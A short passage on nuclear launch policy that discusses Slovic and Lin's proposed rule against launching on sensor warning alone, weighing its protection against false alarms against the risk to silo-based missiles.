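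Slovic and Lin want institutions to protect leaders from their own worst impulses. One such protection would be a rule against launching on sensor data alone, before any warhead has exploded. The rule would prevent a launch in response to any falsified warning, even if the sensors all agreed, but the country would lose some silo-based missiles if the attack was real. Supporters of launch on warning find that unacceptable, because an enemy who knew about the rule might be more tempted to attack the silos. The rule would also do little to prevent an attack prompted by the discovery of an intruder during a war, when a government might mainly fear that it was about to lose the ability to give any order at all.
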